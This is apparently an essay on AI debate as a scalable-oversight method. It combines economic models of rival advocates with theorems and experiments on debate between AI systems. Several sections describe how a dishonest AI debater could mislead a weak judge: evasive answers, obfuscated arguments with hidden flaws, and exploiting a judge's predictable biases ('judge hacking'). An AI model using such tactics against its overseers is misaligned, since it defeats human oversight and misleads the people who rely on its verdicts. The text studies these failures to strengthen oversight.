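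Besides affecting the evidence the parties already have, cross-examination leads both sides to look for less new evidence. A plaintiff who expects to lose more often has less reason to pay for an investigation, and a defendant can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of looking for their own. Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination alone therefore makes the court's decisions worse on average.

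The remedy in their model is redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks follow-up questions. Suppose redirect rescues 16 of the 24 honest plaintiffs who had failed and only 4 of the 24 dishonest ones. Errors then fall to 18, because 8 honest plaintiffs still lose and 10 dishonest ones win. For a given body of evidence, cross-examination and redirect together reduce errors as far as the available questions allow. But the parties still investigate less than they would without cross-examination, so the court's accuracy can rise or fall overall.

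A critic that attacks an AI system's answer is in much the same position as the cross-examiner. The economic model gives a reason to let the system reply, much as American agencies discuss a bid's weaknesses with the bidder before final revisions. But the court in the model also knows how often honest witnesses fail under cross-examination. A judge who took every such failure as proof of dishonesty would make more mistakes, and a determined critic could learn to cause these failures.

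### Paying to find and show the evidence

The generator sellers got their certificates for free. But when a flaw is expensive to find, the first of the four premises, that a rival knows about it, depends on whether anyone has a reason to look. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may investigate better than one neutral expert.

Suppose a county can widen a planned road, narrow it or keep the plan. There may be evidence for widening and evidence for narrowing, and if both are found, they cancel out and the plan stands. Each search costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time. The county official sees any evidence found but not how hard anyone looked, and so pays a bonus only if the plan changes.

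An investigator has a 50% chance of the bonus whether they make one search or both, because the plan changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search costs $1,000 and doesn't raise that chance, so a larger bonus would not induce the investigator to make it. The official does better with two advocates, one paid if the road gets wider and the other if it gets narrower. When both search, each has a 25% chance of winning, so a bonus slightly above $4,000 covers the cost of each advocate's search.

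Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that the arrangement in Dewatripont and Tirole's model works only if the official can promise payments that depend on the decision. Researchers who train AI debaters make such a promise when they set the reward rule. A public buyer seldom pays one firm for finding a fault in another's bid, and a losing bidder usually gets nothing.

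Showing evidence can be expensive too. Lawyers have to review documents, and a bidder that explains why its design works may give away a trade secret. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, found that in such cases adding a second party can leave the judge worse off, even if its interests oppose the first party's.

Suppose a bidder has evidence that would convince the buyer its system is 70% likely to work. If the bidder stays silent, the buyer will put the chance at 50%. The 20-point gain is just worth the cost of showing the evidence. Then a second party arrives with independent evidence. Because the bidder believes the 70% figure, it expects this new evidence to raise the buyer's estimate, on average to 60%, even if it stays silent. Showing its own evidence would now gain it only 10 points, so it doesn't. The buyer ends up with the second party's evidence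 instead of the bidder's, even though the bidder's may have been more useful.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. In January 2015 American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. If a party expects such penalties, adding a second party makes it disclose more, and the judge always benefits from hearing both. A buyer that wants rivals to inform it therefore has reason to make disclosure cheap and to punish concealment.

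### Quality seen through a noisy signal

Bidders who cannot rebut each other have to compete by making better offers, and the buyer has to notice which offer is better. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky 2026) models this case with identical sellers, a fixed price and a buyer who sees only a noisy signal of each product's quality. One of its examples is procurement with a fixed budget.

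If a lone seller could count on the buyer to purchase every time, it would cut quality and keep the savings, so the buyer must sometimes refuse. With more sellers, a poor product is less likely to produce the best signal, so cutting quality pays less. At first, this lets the buyer accept weaker signals without tempting the sellers to cut quality, so more purchases go through but quality stays the same. Stronger competition then raises quality. But if the signals are too noisy, no trade takes place however many sellers there are.

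An invented example shows where the limit lies. A device works with probability *q*. It is worth $250 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the price is fixed at $50, so the buyer breaks even at *q* = 0.2. Making a device of quality *q* costs 100*q*² dollars. Let *R* be how many times likelier the best possible test result is for a working device than for a faulty one. Some number of sellers can support trade only if, at *q* = 0.2,

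(R − 1) / (1 − q + qR) > marginal cost / profit.

The left side measures how fast the chance of the best test result rises with quality, relative to the current level of that chance. The right side is 40/46, or about 0.87. If *R* is 2, the left side is 0.83 and the market fails however many sellers there are. If *R* is 3, the left side is 1.43 and trade is possible with enough sellers. Even then, as the number of sellers grows without limit, the chance that a device works approaches only 27%. If the buyer could see quality directly, two sellers would raise that chance to 71%.

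Here *R* corresponds to the judge's expertise, and below a certain value of *R*, extra rivals add nothing. Rivalry therefore helps only when the judge already has some expertise, unlike in the generator example, where the official was naive. The results differ because the rental firm showed the official evidence about someone else's product, while Wolitzky's sellers only improve their own products and leave the buyer to tell the difference. Wolitzky infers that a buyer facing few sellers has more reason to make the product itself.

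### What each model requires of the judge

| Model | What the judge can lack | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, full proof | Subject knowledge | Ability to check the proof; skill in reading motives and silences |
| Opposed parties, full proof | Subject knowledge; skill in reading silences | Ability to check the proof |
| Opposed parties, limited proof | Subject knowledge; detailed knowledge of motives | Ability to check a refutation; knowledge that the parties conflict |
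| Costly faking | Subject knowledge; ability to check reports | Detailed knowledge of each party's stakes and costs of lying |
| Cross-examination | Knowledge of which evidence exists | Understanding of the evidence shown; knowledge of how often honest witnesses fail |
| Paid advocates | Ability to investigate | Ability to weigh what they find; authority to promise payment |
| Noisy quality | Exact knowledge of quality | Enough subject knowledge or testing skill to get a useful signal |

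Each model begins with a fixed list of options and a judge who already knows what would make one better than another, so someone must still set the question. If the county should have bought a ferry, two bridge firms with perfectly opposed interests will only help the official choose a bridge. The models also assume that the judge is independent enough to always act on the evidence and has the authority to make a decision nobody overrules.

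Of the things a judge may lack, opposed interests best replace subject knowledge, provided that the judge can check what the parties produce. The certificate is easy to check, because the official reads one line and knows the answer. The steel firm's flood survey is nearly as easy. But if the safety of the pier depends on a calculation with ten thousand steps, the official could check any single step but would never get through them all. Theorems about AI debate concern whether two opposed debaters can lead such a judge to the one step that decides the dispute.

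## Computational debate: reducing the judge's task to one step

The concrete firm writes out all ten thousand steps of the pier calculation, and the steel firm looks for a mistake. The steel firm names one step, say line 6,214, and the official has to check only that line. The steel firm wins the dispute if the line is wrong, and the concrete firm wins if it is right.

Correct steps from correct figures cannot produce a false result, so if the answer is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, and a steel firm that has found that line will win. If every line is right, the concrete firm wins whichever line the steel firm names. Computer scientists have proved versions of this for AI debate, where they usually call the debater who makes the argument Alice and the one who challenges it Bob.

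### Cross-examination

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, even if the judge can do only quick computations. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a standard technique that repeatedly halves the calculation. Alice states where the calculation stood at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They then split that half in the same way. This narrows a calculation of ten thousand steps to a single step in 14 rounds.

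This worked less well with people and ordinary language. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from late 2019 in which a team at OpenAI had people debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject, and the debates did not work reliably even when bright judges spent about an hour on one. The team then made the debaters narrow the dispute to a single claim, round by round. Dishonest debaters responded by using vague terms and later claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

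The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question copies of its opponent from earlier in the debate, and these copies cannot communicate with each other. A liar must either have settled every detail in advance, which gives the flaw a definite place, or risk the copies contradicting each other. Human teams can only approximate this, but researchers can copy an AI debater by running the same model without the later part of the debate. In the courtroom model described earlier, cross-examination could make an honest witness look dishonest, but here its purpose is to establish exactly what a debater has claimed.

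Alice commits herself in the same way if she writes out every step of the calculation before Bob speaks. Theorists therefore also use "cross-examination" for this procedure, in which Bob then points to one step and the judge checks it.

### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of such a debate the judge has to read. A problem's *debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read. The paper represents the calculation as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

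Take a circuit with the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 is an AND of the first two inputs, gate 2 is an OR of the last two, and gate 3 is an AND of the first two gates. The correct values are 1, 1 and 1. Alice wants the judge to believe that the final output is 0, so she writes 1, 0 and 0. Bob names gate 2. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate, 0, and its inputs, 0 and 1. An OR of 0 and 1 is 1, so Alice loses. If she had written 1, 1 and 0, Bob would have named gate 3.

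For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge never has to read more than

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For a circuit with about a million (2²⁰) gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob named, one for the value Alice gave it, and two for its inputs. For about a billion (2³⁰) gates, the total is 33.

No debate can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 19 bits could look in at most 524,287 places. If the answer depends on a million bits of input, some of those bits can never affect the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most three bits.

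Only the judge does less work. Alice still writes a million values, and Bob still has to check them. The proof also assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with realistic debaters, and whether a judge can decide debates between actual language models after reading so little.

### What the judge still needs

The judge has to know the rules of the disputed step. In the circuit, the judge must know what kind of gate Bob named, what feeds into it and what such a gate does. For the pier, if line 6,214 multiplies the speed of the water by a coefficient, the official has to know that the formula calls for this.

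The judge also needs correct access to the input. If a line uses the depth of the last flood, the official should look it up in the county's own copy of the survey. If the survey is wrong, the result can be false even when all ten thousand steps are correct, and the steel firm has no faulty line to identify.

The judge must also check that one step correctly, because the verdict depends entirely on it.

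Someone must also set the right question. Cross-examination can show whether the concrete firm applied its formula correctly, but not whether it should have used a different one. The procedure spares the judge almost all of the reading and much of the need for subject knowledge, but the rival's help is useless to a judge who cannot check one line.

### When the steps are human judgments

Most questions people want AI systems to answer do not reduce to AND and OR gates. In an example from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has to find studies, leave out those with clear flaws in their methods, and combine the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires judgment.

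Theorists represent the person who makes such judgments as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question but whose workings nobody can inspect. A single powerful expert can use techniques called interactive proofs to convince a weak judge that a very long calculation is correct, but these techniques require an exact mathematical description of the whole calculation. The main theorems behind them fail when some steps consult an oracle. Two competing experts make efficient checking possible again, so a rival is more valuable when the calculation depends on such judgments.

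In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found an important exception. If the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments were wrong, the judge needs only one expert and can spot-check a few of the judgments. They argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that changes with a few of their answers is not very meaningful. But if the result depends on every answer, a judge with one expert may have to check them all. A rival who knows which answer is wrong can save the judge that work by pointing it out. In theory, competition therefore adds most when a few wrong answers could change the result, provided that the rival can find them.

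### Flaws that neither side can find

In the 2023 procedure, Alice has to write out her full argument in enough detail for a human expert to check it. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. Expanding only the disputed part takes less work. For example, a critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, the critic disputes what one library does, and the judge only has to check which version of the library is installed.

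This shortcut depends on the critic finding the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano, who continued the physics debates, reported in *Debate update* in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often avoid being caught by making an *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors, which nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot always tell which, because a debater who could do so for any X could use that ability to find the factors.

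The dishonest debater can keep dividing the argument in this way. If each round splits the disputed claim into ten parts, only one of which is false, an honest debater who has to guess will pick the false part six rounds in a row only once in a million debates.

The judge cannot solve this by distrusting every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. A dishonest debater can claim that a sound proof must contain an error that nobody can be expected to find. Any step the judge checks will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

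Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. Their physics debates worried them more. They constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying and saw no way for a judge to tell these from honest ones. They chose a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then built on it and repeated the process. The honest arguments were hardly easier to judge. One had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be 99% sure of a part to rule correctly. This evidence comes from a small team that knew the material well and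 did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

Obfuscation is an awkward case for the first of the four premises. The rival knows there is a flaw and would gain by exposing it, but has nothing to show the judge. A bidder is in the same position if it expects a competitor's benefits system to arrive late but cannot say which tasks in the schedule will overrun.

### Prover-estimator debate

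Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a sub-claim on which Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward increases with the size of the error she exposes.

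Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice also has to guess, so she will probably pick a true one, on which Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

The drawback is that Bob can defeat an honest argument that depends on many uncertain parts by doubting each part slightly. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. When no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects the claim even if it is true, which Buhl and colleagues regard as safe but not always useful. They also point out that prover-estimator debate lacks a protection that cross-examination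 gives. Alice could use "flood" to mean a twenty-year flood in one sub-claim and a hundred-year flood in another, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. With Brown-Cohen, they then designed a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem.

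### Rejecting fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, which combine by a rule everyone accepted at the start, and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one sub-claim to debate next. The human judge checks only the last sub-claim.

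In one example, an AI system has written a social science paper and has to defend one of the paper's statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if at least 50 of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Alice says that two-thirds of the papers, or 66, are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without having to know in advance which are bad. The chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, or about one in four. After ten such picks, the chance that he has found at least one bad paper is about 95%.

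Suppose Alice claims only 50 of the 99. If a single one of these is wrong, she loses her majority. A random pick would find that paper one time in 50. To be sure of finding it, Bob would have to check all 50, so he instead objects that the argument is too sensitive.

| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | Fewest false claims if she has no majority | Chance that one random pick finds a false claim |
|---|---|---|
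| 90 | 41 | 46% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. For every set of errors *B* large enough to reverse the conclusion, the weights in the set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is the sensitivity:

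ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ over *B* ≥ 1 for every such set *B*.

With 66 claimed papers, any 17 errors reverse the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50, a single error reverses it, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Bob then picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of hitting an error. The weights matter when some evidence counts for more. If Alice's conclusion in the 66-paper case also requires one particular dataset to be genuine, that sub-claim gets a weight of 1, ρ rises to about 5, and Bob should pick the dataset about one time in five.

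A sub-claim may itself need an argument. If the debate goes through *d* levels and the sensitivity at each is at most ρ, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is one in 64. Running the debate about 300 times, with one human check each time, gives a 99% chance of catching the false claim. If each claim has 99 parts, checking everything at the bottom level would take 970,299 checks.

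In a single debate of this kind, a lying Alice may still have a 63 in 64 chance of escaping. Honesty is her best strategy because an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, but its advantage over lying is small, so training would need many debates to teach her to be honest.

The limit on sensitivity also means that a debater can lose while defending a true claim. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption, Alice's claim is true, but she still loses unless she can find a less fragile argument for it. Li and colleagues consider this natural when each step depends on imprecise human judgment. But some true conclusions depend on every part, such as the claim that a bridge design has no fatal fault.

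The agreed rule for combining sub-claims can also be poor. If 60 of the 99 papers use the same biased dataset, a majority of the 99 is much weaker evidence than it seems. The online post *automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies this as a general weakness of debate, which has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Bob needs to know strikingly little to carry out this procedure, which matters for the comparison between one expert and two. He only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument, calculate the weights and pick at random. A judge with a suitable computer program could do the same, much as Chen and colleagues' judge spot-checks a single expert's work. A rival who knows which papers are bad could catch Alice much sooner, but the guarantee does not depend on that knowledge.

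### The lower bound and the oracle

Li and colleagues also proved that no other procedure can do substantially better under the same conditions. This is because, if one of the 50 papers, chosen at random, is unsound, the judge can't distinguish this from the case where all 50 are sound until someone examines that paper. A judge who has examined ten of the 50 has had only a 20% chance of seeing any difference.

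In general, if the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of *d* levels and the judge makes *m* checks, the chance of a given verdict can differ between two such worlds by at most *m*/ρ*ᵈ*. To be right 99% of the time in both, the judge needs at least 0.98 × ρ*ᵈ* checks, which is 63 when ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. The 300 or so debates described above exceed this minimum, but both numbers grow in proportion to ρ*ᵈ*.

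The limit holds even when Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole argument. But the proof counts Bob's questions to the oracle together with the judge's, and assumes that neither can learn what a person would say about a paper except by asking. A real AI debater has learned a great deal about human judgment in training, and might know without asking that a paper's authors had retracted it. A well-informed rival may therefore still be useful, but the lower bound rules out a general guarantee for fragile arguments unless theorists assume more about what the rival knows or how human judgment works. Interactive proofs get further with ordinary calculations by using the calculation's code, but nobody has such code for human judgment.

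Using an oracle also assumes that its answers are correct. In these theorems, a sub-claim at the bottom of the argument counts as true if the person says it is. The theorems prove that a short debate can reach the conclusion the person would reach by checking every part. Buhl and colleagues treat the truth of that conclusion as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Random and predictable mistakes

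If the judge in the debate about 66 papers is wrong in one check out of ten, at random, an honest Alice loses 10% of her debates and a lying Alice loses 30%. In a quarter of the lying Alice's debates, Bob picks a false paper and the judge correctly rejects it nine times out of ten, which accounts for 22.5 percentage points. In the rest, Bob picks a sound paper and the judge mistakenly rejects it one time in ten, which accounts for the other 7.5. Alice still loses less often when she is honest, and training over many debates can detect the difference. Taking the majority verdict of five independent judges cuts the error rate to below 1%, so the honest Alice loses about 1% of the time and the liar about 25%.

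A different judge might be right about every paper except large studies with biased samples, which the judge always accepts as sound. Such studies may make up 1% of the papers the judge normally sees, so the judge is right 99% of the time on ordinary questions. But if the literature contains 17 of them, Alice can use them as her 17 false claims. The judge will accept whichever paper Bob picks, so Alice can lie without ever losing. Five judges with the same weakness would all make the same mistake.

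Carro and colleagues use the term *judge hacking* for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's biases in this way. Experiments can measure how often real judges have such biases, but an average error rate is a poor measure of the danger, because the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the paper behind the post on correlated evidence, similarly argues that in AI-written safety research, training pressure concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

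The theory handles a judge's random mistakes much better than predictable ones. In the 2023 procedure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice can estimate the share of human raters who would find a flaw in a flawed study, say three-quarters, instead of predicting one person's answer. She wins the point if the actual share is close enough. Repeating the question allows her estimate to be checked even though individual judgments are noisy. The paper leaves open what happens if the judge is always wrong on some set of questions.

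*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers a partial answer. It proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%, so that he could reject the large biased studies himself. Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold under any such set of corrections, which again rules out fragile arguments that happen to be true. The proof covers only debaters with unlimited computing power.

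The meaning of the 1% also depends on which questions it covers. If it covers the questions people ordinarily answer, someone has to know what that range of questions looks like. Researchers can directly observe the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, but using those means assuming that the judge is right about 99% of them, even though a dishonest debater will have chosen them because the judge gets them wrong.

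Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human input will be among the hardest parts of their safety case. They suggest comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that judges who do well there may do worse where nobody can look up the answer.

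## Whether the judge can check what a rival exposes

In the theorems about debate, the judge ends up with a single step to check and can tell whether it is right. In an ordinary dispute, the judge gets a page of argument instead. In such a dispute, the third premise, that a rival can show the judge the flaw, depends on whether the judge can check the argument or can only believe or doubt it.

Whether a claim is checkable is a separate question from whether it is true or persuasive. Suppose the two bridge firms make these claims to the county official:

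| Claim | True? | Can the official check it? | Does it persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last flood dug six metres out of the riverbed | Yes | Yes, in the county's survey | Yes |
| The usual formula underestimates floods on this river | Yes | No | No, it sounds like an excuse |
| None of our foundations has ever moved | No | Only with weeks of enquiries | Yes |
| We have built forty bridges in this state | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it has no bearing on the pier |

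Whether a claim can be checked depends on the judge as well as the claim, since an engineer could test the formula against old flood records. It also depends on what the rival provides. If the steel firm produces a letter from a town where one of the concrete firm's foundations did move, the judge can check this with one telephone call instead of weeks of enquiries.

### Debates about a hidden text

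Early experiments made checking very easy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) adapted the hidden-story experiment of Michael and colleagues, using AI debaters and science-fiction stories. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only the marked ones.

| Judge | No help | One expert | Two rivals |
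|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge with the story in front of it was right 92.5% of the time.

The researchers then made the experts more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model pick the one most likely to win the judge over. Judges became less accurate as a lone expert grew more persuasive, but more accurate when two competing experts did, because the extra skill helped the expert with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge accepted a lone expert's answer about 90% of the time, so a judge less ready to accept it would have made the one-expert setup look better.

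*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. In six, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. The researchers also had each judge answer without help, which gives a third number, A₀, to compare with A₁ (one expert) and A₂ (two rivals).

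On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, A₂ was hardly better than A₀. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, and the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself, also did better alone.

If A₂ is higher than A₁ but no higher than A₀, the rival has only undone the harm done by a lone advocate, which can still be useful. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the expert defended the answer it would have chosen itself, a lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

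A hidden text gives the rival two advantages. The rival can supply evidence that the judge has no other way to get, and checking that a quotation matches the text takes no skill. When nothing is hidden, the rival can only point to something already on the page, and the judge has to do the checking.

### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported an experiment on this harder case. The judge saw the problem and ruled on a proposed answer after hearing either its author alone or its author and a critic. The critic was a second copy of the same model. The problems were 976 programming tasks, where a set of tests settles whether a program works, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

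The researchers scored judges in a way that gives no credit for approving everything. For right answers and wrong answers separately, they calculated

F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are correct, and *R* is the share of answers of that kind that the judge finds. The average of the two is called macro-F1. If 60.8% of answers are right and a judge approves them all, F₁ is 0.756 for right answers and zero for wrong ones. The judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

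| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, one expert | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
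| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three judges and made no difference to two. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but remained significant. Most of the benefit came from catching errors. The three judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

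Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairs. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a stricter requirement than being better at the task. Working alone, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems and gpt-oss-20B solved 59%. But the larger model was no better than the smaller one at spotting a wrong program, so it had nothing useful to tell the judge.

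The other condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself, such as by running through an example. Adding a critic made the smaller gpt-oss model do less of this checking. It worked something out for itself in 82% of the verdicts reviewed when it heard one expert, but in only 31% when a critic joined. Instead, it summarised what the two sides had said and picked one.

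Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. With only five pairs, it is also hard to separate the effect of either condition from that of general ability, because the judges that gained were mostly the more capable ones.

Further argument after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the three pairs that gained, judges who read the rebuttals and judges who did not gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the courtroom model described earlier, letting a witness reply repaired some of the harm that cross-examination did. Here there was little harm to repair, because the critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented objections to right ones. The critics were free to agree with the proposal and had not been trained to win.

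### Mathematics, and whether the judges really checked

In June 2026 the same team added competition mathematics, in a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Judge | Answer alone | Answer and its author's defence | Answer, defence and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
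| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The author's defence made all three judges worse. The critic more than offset this harm for the first judge, roughly offset it for the second and only partly offset it for the third. The first two results count as gains over consultancy, bringing the total to five gains in eight combinations of models and subject. Only the first judge clearly did better than a judge who simply reads the answer. A buyer in the second judge's position would do about as well without hearing the sales pitch.

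The post also casts doubt on how much the judges checked. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right, meaning that it correctly labelled nearly nine cases in ten, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop arises because critics tend to err on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from the critic's superior judgment, with the judge mostly accepting it without checking. The high rates of checking in the earlier table do not contradict this, because the researchers calculated them only from correct verdicts. A judge may also work through an example the critic chose and be misled by it.

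If a judge mostly adopts the critic's opinion, its verdicts can be only about as good as the critic, and the critic's motives matter a great deal. These experiments did not stress-test those motives. A commenter on the post objected that the setup was closer to a grading aid than to an adversarial debate, and suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. The team recalculated the results as the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. All five gains remained, ranging from 5.8 to 14.3 points. The first objection still stands, and the team plans to test what happens when it trains the debaters.

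### Judges much weaker than the debaters

The judges in these pairs were one step behind their debaters, and people supervising advanced AI may be much further behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as this gap grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, which come from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, as the measure of its general ability.

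Engels and colleagues treated debate as a game that the judge wins by choosing the correct answer. On questions designed around common misconceptions, more able judges won more often, but more able debaters were no better at misleading the judge. The researchers had expected the second result, since a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. They then estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for a judge who tosses a coin. The estimate allows for a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model, with the number of links that gives the best chance of success.

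In three other games, including one about finding sabotage hidden in computer code, the estimates were between 9% and 14%. But random play almost never wins those games, so debate's higher estimate is weak evidence in its favour.

These results fit the view that rivalry works only when the judge already has expertise, because accuracy depended on the judge's ability and approached chance as the judge fell further behind the debaters. The evidence is weaker than the single figure makes it look, because the estimate comes from straight lines fitted to the results, votes on a website are a rough measure of ability, and on one of the four sets of questions the judge's ability made little difference either. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that stronger debaters improve verdicts, probably because the story was hidden from their judge, who relied on the debaters for all the evidence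 and so benefited when they were good at finding it.

### When a few checks are worse than none

In a small experiment in 2026, giving the judge a means of checking made it do worse. Two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents. Both debaters had a page-long description of the continent in question, but the judge did not. The judge could pick a few statements from the debate and ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported them. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

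| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With two checks, the larger judge sided with the liar in about 30 of 318 debates, up from 6 with none.

The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from bad answers to its questions. In one debate, it asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text reported the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the model answering the question said no, and the judge stopped trusting an honest debater. The smaller judge more often chose to check a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. After confirming it, the judge concluded that this debater had the better argument. An official might make the same mistake after verifying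 that the concrete firm had built forty bridges.

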